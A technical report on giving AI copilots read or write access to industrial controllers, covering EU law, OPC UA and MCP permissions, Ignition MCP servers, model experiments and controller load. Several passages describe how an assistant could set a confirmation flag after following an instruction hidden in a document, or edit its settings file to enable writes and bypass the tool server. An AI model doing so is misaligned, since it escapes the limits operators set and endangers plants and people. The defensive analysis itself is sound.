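Before a plant relies on a component for safety, an assessor normally wants to know how it can fail. CISA and its partners doubt that AI systems can meet the strict standards for this assessment. They say current international AI standards mainly suit office and business computing, and it is unclear whether tools for explaining a model's reasoning are good enough for industrial control. A model's performance can also drift when a plant changes its production process, so a successful test may go out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

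Standards bodies are making slow progress. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European bodies writing standards for high-risk AI missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management for AI providers.

A plant can avoid part of the problem by certifying something simpler than the model. An assessor could examine a small program that rejects any setpoint above 75 °C without understanding how the copilot chose the setpoint. This works well for a single value with a known safe range, but less well for a rewritten control program, because no simple range separates safe programs from dangerous ones. The assessor would have to examine the finished control program, as with code written by a person.

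### Which arguments depend on the model

The arguments differ in how long they are likely to last. The table gives a judgement on each.

| Argument | Does it apply to other software that writes automatically? | Does it apply to an advisory copilot? | What would better models change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented answers | Other software has faults, but rarely makes up a plausible reason | Yes, if the operator believes the answer | They would weaken it |
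| Varying outputs | Mostly specific to models with built-in randomness | Yes, though a person sees the output first | Higher accuracy would help; variation could remain |
| Delay | Yes, if the software is slow or remote | Only when advice is urgent | Faster models would weaken it; network delay would remain |
| Attack paths | Yes, apart from prompt injection | Partly, through bad advice and exposed data | They might resist prompt injection; the connection would remain |
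| Accountability | Yes | Less, because a person decides | Fewer incidents, but the same question after each one |
| Loss of skill | Yes | Yes | They could strengthen it |
| Certification | Yes, but learned models are harder to analyse | Less, unless safety depends on the advice | Little without new standards and methods |

A vendor whose only reason for keeping its copilot advisory is that models invent things may eventually lose that reason. Concerns about accountability and loss of skill will last longer, but they are also the arguments that apply most widely to older automation, which plants have accepted under certain conditions. Prompt injection is probably the most durable objection specific to language models, unless developers find a way to make models reliably separate instructions from data.

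### What EU law adds

The EU's main rules do not distinguish between copilots that advise and those that write to control systems. The test under the AI Act is whether the system is a safety component. AI used as a safety component in running the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity is high-risk, and its provider must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

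*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the AI Act in July with a new definition of "safety component". A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The recitals exclude from the first of these tests any system intended solely for functions such as user assistance, performance optimisation or automation.

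A copilot that explains alarms might count as user assistance, and one that writes fuel-saving setpoints might count as optimisation, so write access doesn't by itself make a copilot high-risk. The second test is more likely to make it so. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that this test can cover a system that was never meant for safety. A wrong setpoint sent straight to a boiler could meet the test more easily than wrong advice, which an operator can still reject.

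The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include examples in which an advisory design helps keep a system out of the high-risk category. A system that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk, partly because it doesn't act by itself and only adds to the operator's options. Patrol robots in heating plants also fall outside the category, because they can detect a fault but can't intervene.

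Other examples do not fit that pattern. An AI pressure sensor in a water network is high-risk, although it only measures. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns is also high-risk, but a very similar one whose findings a human operator checks is not. The maker of a grid copilot would have trouble telling from these two anomaly detectors whether its own product is high-risk.

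Human approval doesn't settle the classification either. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft as classifying systems by their intended purpose, whether or not a person is involved. The Act exempts preparatory tasks, but the European Commission says a system that produces a specific recommendation on a case doesn't qualify. A copilot with a safety role could therefore be high-risk even if it only recommends closing a valve.

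This part of the Act covers only operators that a member state has designated as critical entities. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that the same system is not covered when another operator uses it. A copilot could be high-risk at a large water company but not at a factory with its own treatment plant. The Commission's guidelines are also only a non-binding draft, published in May, before the new definition became law.

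The July amendment postponed the duties for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. Adding write access to an older copilot would probably count as a significant change, which gives vendors another reason to hesitate.

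The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more likely to affect factories. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, says that software, including AI, can count as a safety component under the regulation. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", manufacturers must log safety-relevant decisions and ensure a person can still intervene. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* adds that safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning are in a higher-risk category. A copilot whose model stays fixed after delivery may not count as self-evolving, and one that only drafts code may not be a safety component.

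The amendment also means that most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Eurogip, a French body that works on occupational risks, says this should in principle spare manufacturers a second conformity assessment. Depending on when the Commission acts, machine builders could work under the new machinery rules for up to a year and a half before the AI requirements take effect.

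## How a model's tool call becomes a write to a controller

Most of the dangers of write access arise only if the model's output reaches a controller. That output must first pass through several pieces of software, most of which can reject a command.

Suppose the heated tank holds a different product today, at 55 °C, and an operator types "raise the tank temperature to 62 °C" into a copilot with write access. The copilot reaches the controller through OPC UA, a standard protocol that software uses to read and write values and call functions on industrial devices.

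### From the request to the tool call

The model receives the operator's sentence together with a system prompt, the standing instructions from the copilot's developer. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek et al., 2025) describes a copilot built for a Siemens PLC. Its system prompt lists the values the model can use, each with a name, a data type and a NodeId, the identifier an OPC UA server uses to find it. On the test rig, the temperature has the NodeId "ns=4;i=12" and is a 16-bit integer.

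The model can refuse the request at this stage or ask which tank the operator means, but nothing forces it to do either. If the list contains two similar tanks and the model picks the wrong one, the write will probably pass the later checks, because the other tank's setpoint is also writable.

A stale value can also lead the copilot to write the wrong setpoint. If a colleague has already put the tank back to 70 °C, writing 62 °C lowers the temperature when the operator asked to raise it. The copilot can notice this only if it reads the setpoint again just before writing, instead of relying on a reading from ten minutes earlier in the conversation.

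The model then chooses a function from the descriptions that the MCP server supplies, and writes a structured call. In simplified form it looks like this:

`write_variable(node = "ns=4;i=12", type = Int16, value = 62)`

The number 62 no longer has a unit attached. It is correct if the controller stores whole degrees Celsius. If the controller stores tenths of a degree, a common way to fit decimals into a whole number, the tank gets a setpoint of 6.2 °C. If the machine is set up in Fahrenheit, 62 means about 17 °C. The OPC Foundation, which maintains the protocol, strongly advises that servers publish each value's unit, but its *5 Model* makes this optional for most types of value.

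The MCP server receives the call and runs the matching function. The function is ordinary code, so it can reliably reject an unknown tag (the name under which control software stores a value), a word where a number belongs, or a temperature outside fixed limits. It is also a better place for the controller's address and login details than the system prompt, where the model could repeat them in an answer. Hofmann and colleagues put them in the system prompt.

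### From the tool server to the tank

The function opens a session with the controller's OPC UA server, which checks the login and either refuses the connection or sets what the session may do. But if the copilot uses an operator's account, the server will give it the operator's rights.

According to the OPC Foundation's *5.11.4 Write*, the server can then reject the write because the node is not writable, the user lacks permission, the data type is wrong or the value is out of range. The range check may offer limited protection, because OPC UA lets a server publish a value's normal operating range but also lets each server decide whether to accept, reject or clamp a write outside it. Clamping replaces the value with the nearest permitted one, so a request for 620 °C might set the tank to 95 °C.

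One OPC UA write request can change several values, but the standard does not define the order in which the server processes them. A copilot that sends a new motor speed and a start command in the same request may start the machine at the old speed. Some of the writes can also fail while others succeed. OPC UA doesn't reverse the successful ones, so the copilot's developer has to make the software that sends the request undo them.

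Once the number 62 is in the controller's memory, the control program uses it on its next cycle. But if the tank's setpoint normally comes from a recipe or an outer control loop, the program may overwrite the new value almost immediately, and the copilot gets no error because the write itself succeeded.

After writing a setpoint, a copilot should read it back rather than rely on the success code alone, because one OPC UA success code means that the value reached an intermediate system but the server doesn't know whether it reached the device. Requiring an exact match can also mislead the copilot, because servers silently round values that are more precise than they support. A setpoint of 62.25 may come back as 62.2, and a copilot that treats the difference as a failure may keep retrying the write.

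A matching setpoint shows only that the controller has the value. If the steam valve is stuck, the tank stays at 55 °C, and the copilot has to check the temperature sensor some minutes later to detect the failure.

### Users, roles and methods in OPC UA

Each OPC UA node that holds a value has an access level, a set of yes-or-no flags. OPC Foundation's *8.57 AccessLevelType* lists separate flags for reading the current value, writing it, reading its history and changing its history. An engineer can leave the write flag off for the tank's measured temperature so that no OPC UA client can overwrite the reading. The setpoint needs the flag on because the operator's screen writes to it, so the server has to distinguish the screen from the copilot.

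The OPC Foundation's *4.9 Roles* suggests a standard set of roles, including Observer, which can only read, and Operator, which can also write some live values. A server can assign roles based on the user's login, the application's certificate, the network address the client connects to, or a combination of these.

In the OPC Foundation's worked example, a user called Joe can write a setpoint from the software on his operator station. He can't read the measurements when he logs in through a generic program, because his operator role applies only to that station's software. A plant could likewise give its copilot a separate certificate and the Observer role, so that the copilot couldn't write even with Joe logged in. This fails if the vendor builds the copilot into the operator station's software and both use the same certificate, because the server can't distinguish Joe's click from the model's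 call.

Permissions from different roles add up. Giving the copilot's account the Observer role does not restrict it if the account is already an Operator.

Permission to call methods also matters. OPC UA devices can offer methods, which are functions that a client calls by name, such as one that empties a tank. OPC Foundation's *8.55 PermissionType* lists permission to call methods separately from permission to write values, and the suggested Supervisor role can call methods but not write values. A copilot with that role could not change the tank's setpoint but might be able to empty the tank.

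On a spray-coating machine that Hofmann and colleagues connected to a model, writing "Apply Coating" to a text variable starts the robot. To make a copilot advisory-only, an engineer has to know what each method and each writable value does on the machine it is connected to.

All of this depends on the controller supporting it, and OPC Foundation's *4.12 Roles* allows manufacturers to implement all, part or none of the role system. Where they implement it, an engineer can set permissions for a whole group of nodes and, according to OPC Foundation's *5.2.9 RolePermissions*, override them for a single node. On Beckhoff's controllers, for example, engineers can set rights for each user group, down to individual variables, as Beckhoff's *Access rights* describes.

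### Modbus and other protocols without users

Modbus dates from 1979 and is still common. A standard Modbus request contains a device number, a code for the operation (such as reading or writing), a memory address and the data. It has no field for the sender's identity or role, so the controller treats a write from the copilot like one from the operator station. The memory address also has no name, unit or descriptive data type, which makes it easier to write a correct number to the wrong place.

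A plant can still keep a copilot read-only over Modbus, but this usually requires equipment in front of the controller, such as a gateway that passes on read requests and drops the rest. A newer, secure version of Modbus adds certificates and roles, but many older controllers don't support it.

### When a historian can write

A historian is normally a safer data source for a copilot than the controller, because queries to the historian's database, such as one for last week's tank temperatures, never reach the controller.

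But historians have interfaces for writing too. OPC UA has separate permissions to insert, modify and delete historical values. A copilot with these permissions can't open the steam valve, but it could erase evidence that the tank overheated, or leave false readings that a person or another copilot later relies on. Some historian connectors can also send values back to the control system, such as a setpoint calculated by an optimisation program. Where an engineer has set up such a return path, writing to the historian can change the process.

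A plant that wants to use its historian as a barrier should therefore give the copilot permission only to read history, and check whether any stored value feeds back into control. The copilot would then have only older data to work with. A stored temperature may be good enough to explain yesterday's fault but too old to justify a new setpoint.

### MCP's labels for tools

Since March 2025, an MCP server has been able to attach four labels to a tool to describe its risks. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) describes the labels as a way to tell the client whether a tool is read-only, destructive or idempotent, and whether it reaches outside its local environment. An idempotent tool has no further effect if the model calls it again with the same inputs, so a tool that sets the tank to 62 °C is idempotent, but one that raises its temperature by 7 degrees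 isn't.

The default assumptions for a tool without labels are that it can make changes, that those changes may be destructive, and that repeating a call may have further effects (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client (the chat program or agent software) can use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

The labels do not enforce anything. The project calls them all hints and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If a function labeled read-only contains code that writes a setpoint, calling it still changes the setpoint. This could happen by accident, for example if someone adds a write to an existing function and forgets to update its label. An engineer would learn more about what a function can do from its code and its account's permissions than from its label.

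### An experiment with four machine values

Hofmann and colleagues gave their models three tools: one to read a value, one to set it, and one to adjust it by an amount or a percentage. The adjusting tool does the arithmetic, so the model doesn't have to calculate, for example, 90 per cent of the current temperature. They wanted to reduce invented numbers and make smaller models usable.

In one test, five models each received the same 50 commands for a Siemens S7-1500, a widely used PLC. The PLC held a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields, and each command required changing between one and four of these values. A command counted as correct only if every value ended up right.

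GPT-5 mini got 49 of the 50 right, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano each got 48, and the open-weight models gpt-oss:20b and Qwen3:32b each got 45. Newer models would probably do better, but the kinds of mistakes these models made are still informative.

Nine of the errors were wrong signs. GPT-5 was told to reduce the motor speed by 10 and increased it by 10 instead. On the heated tank, the same mistake would raise the temperature setting from 70 °C to 80 °C instead of lowering it to 60 °C. OPC UA's permission and type checks would not block this write, because the copilot is allowed to write to that node and 80 is a valid number. The mistake was possible because the adjusting tool accepted both positive and negative amounts. Separate tools for increasing and decreasing a value, each accepting only positive numbers, might prevent some of these errors, though a model could still choose the wrong tool.

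In three cases a model repeated a call that had already worked. Qwen3 did this and raised the speed by 40 instead of 20. With a tool that sets the final speed, the repeated call would have changed nothing. Two errors came from misreading a verb, as when GPT-5 nano took "drop motorspeed 5" to mean a speed of 5. In another error, gpt-oss used the adjusting tool when it should have set the value.

GPT-5 mini's only failure in 50 attempts was to ask the user to confirm its interpretation, which the researchers counted as incorrect. It made no wrong changes, and in a plant, asking would often be the best response to an ambiguous command. The scoring measures how often a model carries out a command without help, which isn't quite the same as how safe it is.

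The researchers then moved the system to the spray-coating machine, where an operator speaks to a local model with eight billion parameters. When asked to start the process with 20 per cent more speed, the model adjusts the speed, writes the start command and tells the operator what it did. The model can also read each setting's minimum and maximum, which the machine publishes. Hofmann and colleagues mention human approval as a possible addition. Their work shows that the method can work on real equipment, but they report no success rate for the machine, so its reliability there is unknown.

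### An experiment with machine skills

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026), from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, describes a system that gives agents more freedom. The agents control a small simulated factory that puts wooden blocks on plates. Six modules surround a conveyor, and each exposes its skills, such as inserting or inspecting a block, as OPC UA methods. An MCP server for each module turns these methods into tools. Only that server has the module's network address, so the model never handles it.

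Separate software tracks the factory's state and removes impossible actions from the agents' tool lists before every call to the model. For example, an agent can't request an inspection until there is a plate in the inspection module. This is a firmer limit than a prompt instruction because the model doesn't receive the removed tools. But the filter only rules out impossible actions, and it can be wrong if the tracked state is wrong.

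The team compared a single agent in charge of everything, agents that message one another, and a coordinator that gives tasks to other agents. Each arrangement used the open-weight model Gemma 4 and attempted each of nine production tasks ten times. The single agent and the messaging agents both completed 93 per cent of their runs, while the coordinated group completed 87 per cent. All three succeeded every time on the five simplest tasks.

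The hardest tasks included faults in which a call reported success but nothing moved. When a stretch of conveyor failed in this way, the coordinated group found another route in all ten runs, the messaging agents in five, and the single agent in four. As with the stuck steam valve, an agent that trusts the return message will treat the task as finished.

When the researchers stopped supplying the factory's current state with each call, the single agent's success rate fell from 93 to 88 per cent overall, and from 40 to 20 per cent on the conveyor fault. Without it, the agent had trouble telling whether a machine was broken or its own picture of the factory was wrong.

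The coordinated group did worst when all the blocks in one module were defective, completing only two of its ten runs. In the other eight, it sent work back and forth between assembly and inspection for about 17 minutes on average, until time ran out. In a real factory, this would waste material and wear out equipment, even though each call was permitted.

Agents can evidently recover from some faults that nobody programmed them to handle, which supports giving them write access. But the factory was simulated, without sensor noise or network delays. Köhle and colleagues also suggest a more cautious use, in which agents work out a production program in simulation and an engineer approves it before it runs on real machines.

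### Ignition's official MCP module

Inductive Automation's Ignition is a platform for collecting plant data and building operator screens. Inductive Automation (2025) announced an MCP module for it in September 2025, as a proof of concept with a release planned for 2026. Posts in the forum thread *Ignition MCP Server* gave the first quarter of 2026 as the target. paul-griffith (2026) announced a preview on 13 February in *Anyone testing ChatGPT ability to rewrite JSON to create content?*, but the full release did not come out that quarter.

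As of December 2026, the module is still in early access. The company now plans the full release for February 2027, as part of Ignition 2027, according to the forum thread *MCP Module Early Access*. That version will have a configuration web page and some ready-made tools. The preview will keep working with Ignition 8.3 but will get no new features.

The preview of Inductive Automation's MCP module comes without any tools. The company's post *MCP Module Early Access* explains that users write a script for each tool and decide which ones to expose. Whether a copilot can write to a controller through the module therefore depends on the customer's scripts. The sample configuration uses a wildcard to expose every tool in a project, although users can list individual tools instead. With the wildcard, if someone later adds a script that writes setpoints, it would be available to the model too.

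Access also requires a key with the right security level, which has caused trouble for users. Later in the thread *MCP Module Early Access*, users reported that Ignition refused every connection, and one got the same refusal after opening a test server to the public. Refusing valid connections is safer than accepting unauthorized ones, but some users responded by loosening other settings, such as the requirement for encrypted connections. Engineers who do this on a test system may forget to reverse it before production.

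Most early users seem more interested in engineering than in running plants. About 80 per cent of those who answered the company's download survey wanted help developing projects, such as writing scripts and building screens.

### The community server ignition-mcp

Engineers who don't want to write their own tools can install ignition-mcp, an independent project with 43 of them. Socket's *ignition-mcp*, a software-security company's copy of the project's documentation, describes four safeguards:

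- Writes are off until someone sets a master switch, `IGNITION_ALLOW_WRITES`, to true.
- An optional allowlist restricts which tags the assistant can write to.
- Every call that makes a change must include `confirm=true`.
- To delete a project or a screen, the assistant must repeat its exact name.

The assistant sets the confirm flag itself. According to the documentation, it does so only after the user agrees, but the server cannot check this. The assistant can set the flag without the user's agreement if it misunderstands a reply or follows an instruction hidden in a document. Requiring the assistant to repeat a project's name has the same weakness, though it may prevent the assistant from accidentally deleting the wrong project.

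The master switch is stronger because the server's code checks it, but it covers every tool that makes changes. A user who turns it on to get help with screens therefore also enables writes to live tags. The allowlist can limit which tags are writable, but it is unset by default. It also doesn't limit the values written to a permitted tag, so if a plant allows writes to the tank's setpoint, a write of 620 °C will go through just as 62 °C would, unless Ignition or the controller rejects it.

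The installation process makes the switch even less effective. The assistant needs an add-on called the bridge to read live tag values, and the quick-start instructions have users enable writes so that the assistant can install it. Someone who only wants to read temperatures may therefore turn on writes in the first ten minutes. Users can install the bridge manually instead. For those who do enable writes, the instructions include no reminder to turn the switch off afterwards.

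The instructions also tell users to give the assistant's key both read and write access to Ignition. "Read-only by default" therefore applies only to the tool server, and the account it uses can already make changes. The key and the switch are both in a settings file on the user's computer, so a coding agent that can edit files there might change the switch or use the key to contact Ignition directly. The documentation does advise trying any write-capable tool on a non-production system first.

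### Where to put the limit

A developer can limit a copilot in the prompt, in the tool server or in the device. The developer can also run it in an isolated runtime, a closed environment where outside software controls what the copilot can reach. OpenShell, used in Rockwell's December demonstration, is one such runtime.

| Place | What it can refuse | How an unwanted write could get through |
|---|---|---|
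| Prompt | Anything the developer can describe in words | The model misreads the request or follows a hidden instruction |
| Tool server | Missing functions, unlisted tags, values outside set limits | Someone turns on a switch, or the agent uses the same login through another program |
| Device | Writes and method calls that the account has no permission for | The copilot uses an operator's account, or the device doesn't support roles |
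| Isolated runtime | Files, programs and connections outside its policy | The policy allows the connection, and the value sent over it is wrong |

Prompts can guide a model's behavior, such as asking when a request is ambiguous, but they are a poor choice as the only limit on what it can do. A tool server is a much better place to enforce limits, provided that the agent has no other way to reach the controller. An isolated runtime can block other routes. With ignition-mcp, for instance, it could hide the settings file and block direct connections to Ignition. It is less suited to judging commands, particularly if the agent's connection to the controller is encrypted and the runtime can't distinguish reads from writes.

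Permissions in the device are the best basis for an advisory-only copilot, because they apply whichever program sends the command and whatever the model has read. A copilot that may write needs further checks, because a device that allows writes to the tank's setpoint will usually accept a foolish change as well as a sensible one. The tool server can add numeric limits, but none of the four would reliably catch a lost minus sign if the result stayed within those limits, so someone would have to compare the old and new values with the original request.

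## Risks of read-only access to old controllers

A copilot with read-only access can still disturb a plant, because the controller has to process each read request. Older controllers may lack the spare capacity that modern ones usually have, and some fail when they receive messages their programmers never expected.

### How reading slows control

In many controllers, one processor both runs the control program and answers requests from the network. Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2014), a manual for the S7-1500, explains how the two compete. By default, communication may take up to half of the processor's time, or 500 microseconds of every millisecond. If one cycle of the program takes a time T without communication, and communication uses p per cent of the processor, the cycle takes

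T × 100 / (100 − p)

When communication uses 50 per cent of the processor's time, the control program's cycle takes twice as long, and at 20 per cent it takes a quarter longer. The program can use any time that communication doesn't need, so the cycle slows only when somebody sends requests.

A slow cycle can stop the controller. The S7-1500 has a default limit of 150 ms per cycle, and a program that normally needs 80 ms would exceed it under the full communication load, when it would need 160 ms. Unless an engineer has loaded a routine to handle this error, the controller then goes into STOP and no longer runs the control program. Engineers can protect urgent parts of the program by giving them a higher priority than communication. An extra 80 ms makes no difference to the heated tank, whose temperature changes over minutes, but it could matter on a machine that fills moving bottles.

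Older Rockwell controllers have a similar setting, the system overhead time slice. Rockwell Automation's *Ratio between Continuous Task and Service Communication* shows that at 10 per cent the controller spends 9 ms on its continuous program for every 1 ms of communication, and at 90 per cent the ratio is reversed. Raising the figure speeds up messages but may slow the control program, according to Rockwell's *Configure the System Overhead Time Slice*. Tasks that run on a timer or in response to an event take priority over both. According to Rockwell's *Guidelines to identify and manage tasks*, the controller handles unscheduled communication only when no such task is running, so on a busy controller the operator's screen may slow down before the process does. *5 Reasons to Choose High-Performance Processors*, a blog post by the distributor Rexel USA, describes newer Rockwell models with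 a separate processor for communication, which removes the trade-off.

Even orderly data collection lengthens a controller's cycle. iba, which makes data-collection software, measured this effect for its own tool on several Siemens controllers. Each block of 32 analogue and 32 digital signals added at most 13 ms on the slowest model and 0.75 ms on the fastest. The tests used up to eight blocks, which could add about a tenth of a second on the slowest model.

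A controller can also run out of connections. Schneider Electric's *What is the max Modbus TCP client and server connection number* lists four connections for the company's own protocol on the M258 controller, and the operator's screen and an OPC server can each take one. ABB's *AC500-eCo processor modules* lists small controllers that accept five OPC UA connections and sample values at most once a second. ABB's *Protocol Limitation* lists up to 100 connections for the largest AC500 models. If a copilot opens a new session for every question and never closes the old ones, the operator's screen could be unable to reconnect after a restart.

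### Scans and floods that stopped equipment

The best-known incidents involve the ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address in a range to find out which ones reply. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, describes a sweep on a network that controlled nine-foot robot arms. One arm, whose controller had been on standby, swung through about 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of its reach. In a chip factory, someone ran a sweep to inventory the network. A system that controlled production hung, and the factory lost $50,000 worth of wafers.

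In Duggan's third case, a gas utility hired consultants to test the security of its office network. The consultants strayed into a part of the network that connected directly to the control system. The control system locked up, and the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) repeats all three cases and cites the Sandia report, so the two documents are not independent evidence. Duggan's report, dated March 2005, names no companies and gives no dates for the cases. He explains that such systems fail because their processors are often generations behind those in office computers, their networks are slow, and sloppy programming can go unnoticed for years, until a scanner sends messages that normal use never produces.

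A better documented case happened at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama on 19 August 2006. *Information Notice 2007-15* (2007), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how Unit 3 lost both of the pumps that recirculate water through the reactor after the controllers for their variable-speed drives stopped responding. Operators shut the reactor down by hand, as their procedures required. It had been running at 40 per cent power, according to an NRC letter from July 2007.

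The plant's owner traced the failure to excessive traffic on an internal network. Tests showed that the drive controllers could fail at traffic levels within the network's capacity of only 10 megabits per second. Nobody established where the traffic came from. A PLC in the water-treatment system failed at the same moment. It may have caused the excess traffic or failed because of it, and its manufacturer thought the latter more likely. NIST attributes the pump failure to unresponsive PLCs, which goes further than the regulator's findings.

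Network traffic can disrupt a device even when it is meant for other devices. The NRC explains that every device on a basic network has to read each broadcast message before it can ignore it. At Browns Ferry, only equipment outside the safety systems stopped responding, but losing the pumps put the reactor into a potentially unstable state of high power and low water flow. The owner disconnected the drive controllers before restarting the reactor and developed firewalls that limit connections and traffic to vulnerable devices.

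Niedermaier, Malchow and colleagues have since reproduced the effect deliberately. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, they flooded 16 devices from six vendors with network packets and found all but one susceptible. They measured the effect on the electrical outputs that drive the process, not just on the network connection. CISA's *PLC Cycle Time Influences (Update A)* (2019) warns of the same weakness in controllers from ABB, Phoenix Contact, Schneider, Siemens and WAGO. These tests show that the mechanism is real, but not how often a copilot would trigger it, because a deliberate flood contains far more traffic than a copilot's queries normally would.

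None of these cases involved a language model. NIST's list of incidents includes none caused by a copilot, and the table of AI risks from CISA and its partners does not mention the load that reading puts on controllers. The lack of reports is weak evidence that reading is safe, because NIST published its list in 2023, before most current copilots went on sale, and a plant has little reason to publish a report when an operator's screen freezes for ten seconds.

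### What an agent adds to ordinary polling

An operator's screen or a historian normally polls the controller for the same values at the same interval, so an engineer can measure that load once, when the system goes into service. An agent chooses what to read as it works. If an operator asks why a tank runs cold, the agent may read the temperature, then every steam valve, then everything with "steam" in its name. The same question tomorrow may produce different reads, so a test can't establish the maximum load unless other software caps it.

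An OPC UA client can also browse a server's values level by level, so an agent that doesn't have the name of the tank's sensor may go through thousands of entries before it reads anything useful. The tool server can avoid most of this by browsing once, at a quiet time, and saving the list.

Retries make an overload worse. If a controller takes too long to reply, the communication software may send the request again while the first is still queued. The model may then receive an error message and call the tool again. If the model calls the tool three times and the software tries three times per call, the controller receives nine requests for one value. Several operators may also ask questions at once, most likely when something has gone wrong in the plant.

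An agent with a command line could repeat the wafer incident. A ping sweep is a standard way to list the devices on an office network, so an agent might well run one if an engineer asked for an inventory. Withholding write permission in the controllers would not prevent this, because a ping is not a write. Duggan recommends methods that put no traffic on the control network, such as reading switch address tables and router configuration files, listening passively, and following the cables by hand.

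### Reading 5,000 registers

Suppose that a copilot wants a full picture of a process whose values fill 5,000 registers in an old controller. A register is a 16-bit memory location, and one temperature may take up two of them. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification* (2006) allows a client to read between 1 and 125 registers per request, and they have to be next to one another. The copilot therefore needs at least 5,000 / 125 = 40 requests, and more if the values are scattered. At 50 ms per request, the reading takes

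40 × 50 ms = 2,000 ms = 2 seconds

A one-second refresh is impossible, however fast the copilot's computer is. Newer software doesn't change the limit. Apache PLC4X's *Modbus (TCP/UDP/Serial)*, the manual for an open-source driver, still gives a default maximum of 125 registers per request.

Fifty milliseconds is a realistic figure for old equipment. Schneider Electric's *What is the maximum Modbus port speed on the M340 CPU?* lists the controller's maximum serial port speed as 38,400 baud. At that speed, a full reply of about 255 bytes takes roughly 70 ms, not counting the time the controller needs to prepare it. On Ethernet, the limit is often the controller's cycle time. A Schneider catalogue page, *Processing capacities of Modicon platforms*, gives a typical cycle of 50 to 100 ms. The smallest models listed handle one general request per cycle through each network module, plus four for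 one common type of register. The largest handle up to 20, so they could answer all 40 requests within two or three cycles.

The operator's screen uses the same link as the copilot. If it reads 250 registers every second, each read takes two requests and 100 ms. When a Schneider M580 receives more requests than it can process in one cycle, it queues them first-in, first-out, according to Schneider Electric's *What is the max no. of M580 Modbus Requests*. If the old controller has a similar queue, the screen's requests wait behind any that the copilot sent earlier.

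| What the copilot sends | Longest time for the screen to update |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 s |
| All 40 requests at once | 2.1 s |
| 40 requests, each sent after the previous reply | About 0.2 s |
| All 40 requests at once for each of five users | 10.1 s |
| 40 new requests every second | Grows by 1.1 s every second until the queue is full |

In the last row, the copilot and the screen together send 42 requests per second over a link that can handle 20, so the queue grows by 22 requests, or 1.1 seconds of work, every second. The third row shows the benefit of simply making the copilot wait for each reply before it sends the next request. Its reading then takes about 2.2 seconds instead of 2, and the operator will hardly see a difference.

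Operators can miss a developing fault if their screens respond slowly. In June 1999, a pipeline at Bellingham, Washington, leaked 237,000 gallons of petrol, which caught fire and killed three people. NIST reports that the control system performed poorly just before and during the accident, which kept the staff from seeing the problem and reacting to it. NIST doesn't attribute the slowness to read requests, but a copilot that fills a controller's queue with them could similarly keep an operator from noticing a fault.

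Twenty Modbus requests per second take up all the capacity of the controller in this example but use less than 1 per cent of a 10-megabit network, so monitoring bandwidth would not reveal the problem. In the fictional generator project that CISA and its partners describe, data collection may use up to 80 per cent of the bandwidth, but a plant with old controllers needs a limit on requests per device.

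### Ways to reduce the load

Most remedies give the copilot older data or less of it. The figures below assume the same controller, which takes 40 requests to read in full.

| Remedy | Load on the controller | Age of the data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read from the historian | None beyond the existing collection | At least the collection interval, from seconds to minutes | Only values that somebody chose to store |
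| Read from a replica, a second server with a copy of the values | One scheduled copy | The copying interval plus any delay | Another server to maintain |
| Keep each reading in a cache for 10 seconds | At most one full reading per 10 seconds | Up to 12 seconds | Recent changes may be missing |
| Limit the copilot to 4 requests per second | A fifth of capacity | Up to 10 seconds for a full reading | Slow answers |
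| Restrict the copilot to a fixed list of 250 registers | Two requests per reading | About 0.1 second | No answers about other values |
| Let a separate data collector read for every client | One fixed schedule | The collector's interval | If it fails, every client loses its data |

A historian is little help with a fault that involves a variable it doesn't record, such as an internal timer in the control program. A replica can hold more variables, and a plant can place it behind one-way hardware so that no request from the copilot can reach the controller. Pushing data out of the plant, as the agencies prefer, also helps limit load because the plant controls the rate.

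Caching helps most when many users request the same data. Ten operators who each trigger a full reading would generate 400 requests and occupy the link for 20 seconds, but with a shared cache they would generate only 40 requests. Caching helps little when an agent reads a different part of the controller each time, so a rate limit is also necessary. The limit should apply to all users combined, because ten users each sending 4 requests per second would send twice what the link can carry. When the copilot reaches the limit, the tool server should tell the model how long to wait, since a plain error can prompt the model to retry.

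A fixed list of permitted reads is the easiest remedy to test, because an engineer can measure the load once, as with ordinary polling. But somebody has to extend the list whenever operators need an answer it doesn't cover, and each extension adds load.

Plants can also change the controller's settings. For example, cutting the S7-1500's communication share from 50 to 20 per cent protects the control program, but it also slows replies to the operator's screen, and Siemens advises keeping the default where possible. Replacing an old controller with a faster one addresses the cause, but requires new hardware, a shutdown and retesting of the control program.

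### When old data makes advice wrong

The acceptable age of a reading depends on how fast the value changes. The possible error is roughly the rate of change multiplied by the age. If a heated tank warms by 2 °C per minute, a reading that is 12 seconds old is off by 0.4 °C, which hardly affects any advice. If the pressure in a vessel rises by half a bar per second, a reading of the same age is off by 6 bar, and a copilot might report a normal pressure when the relief valve is about to open.

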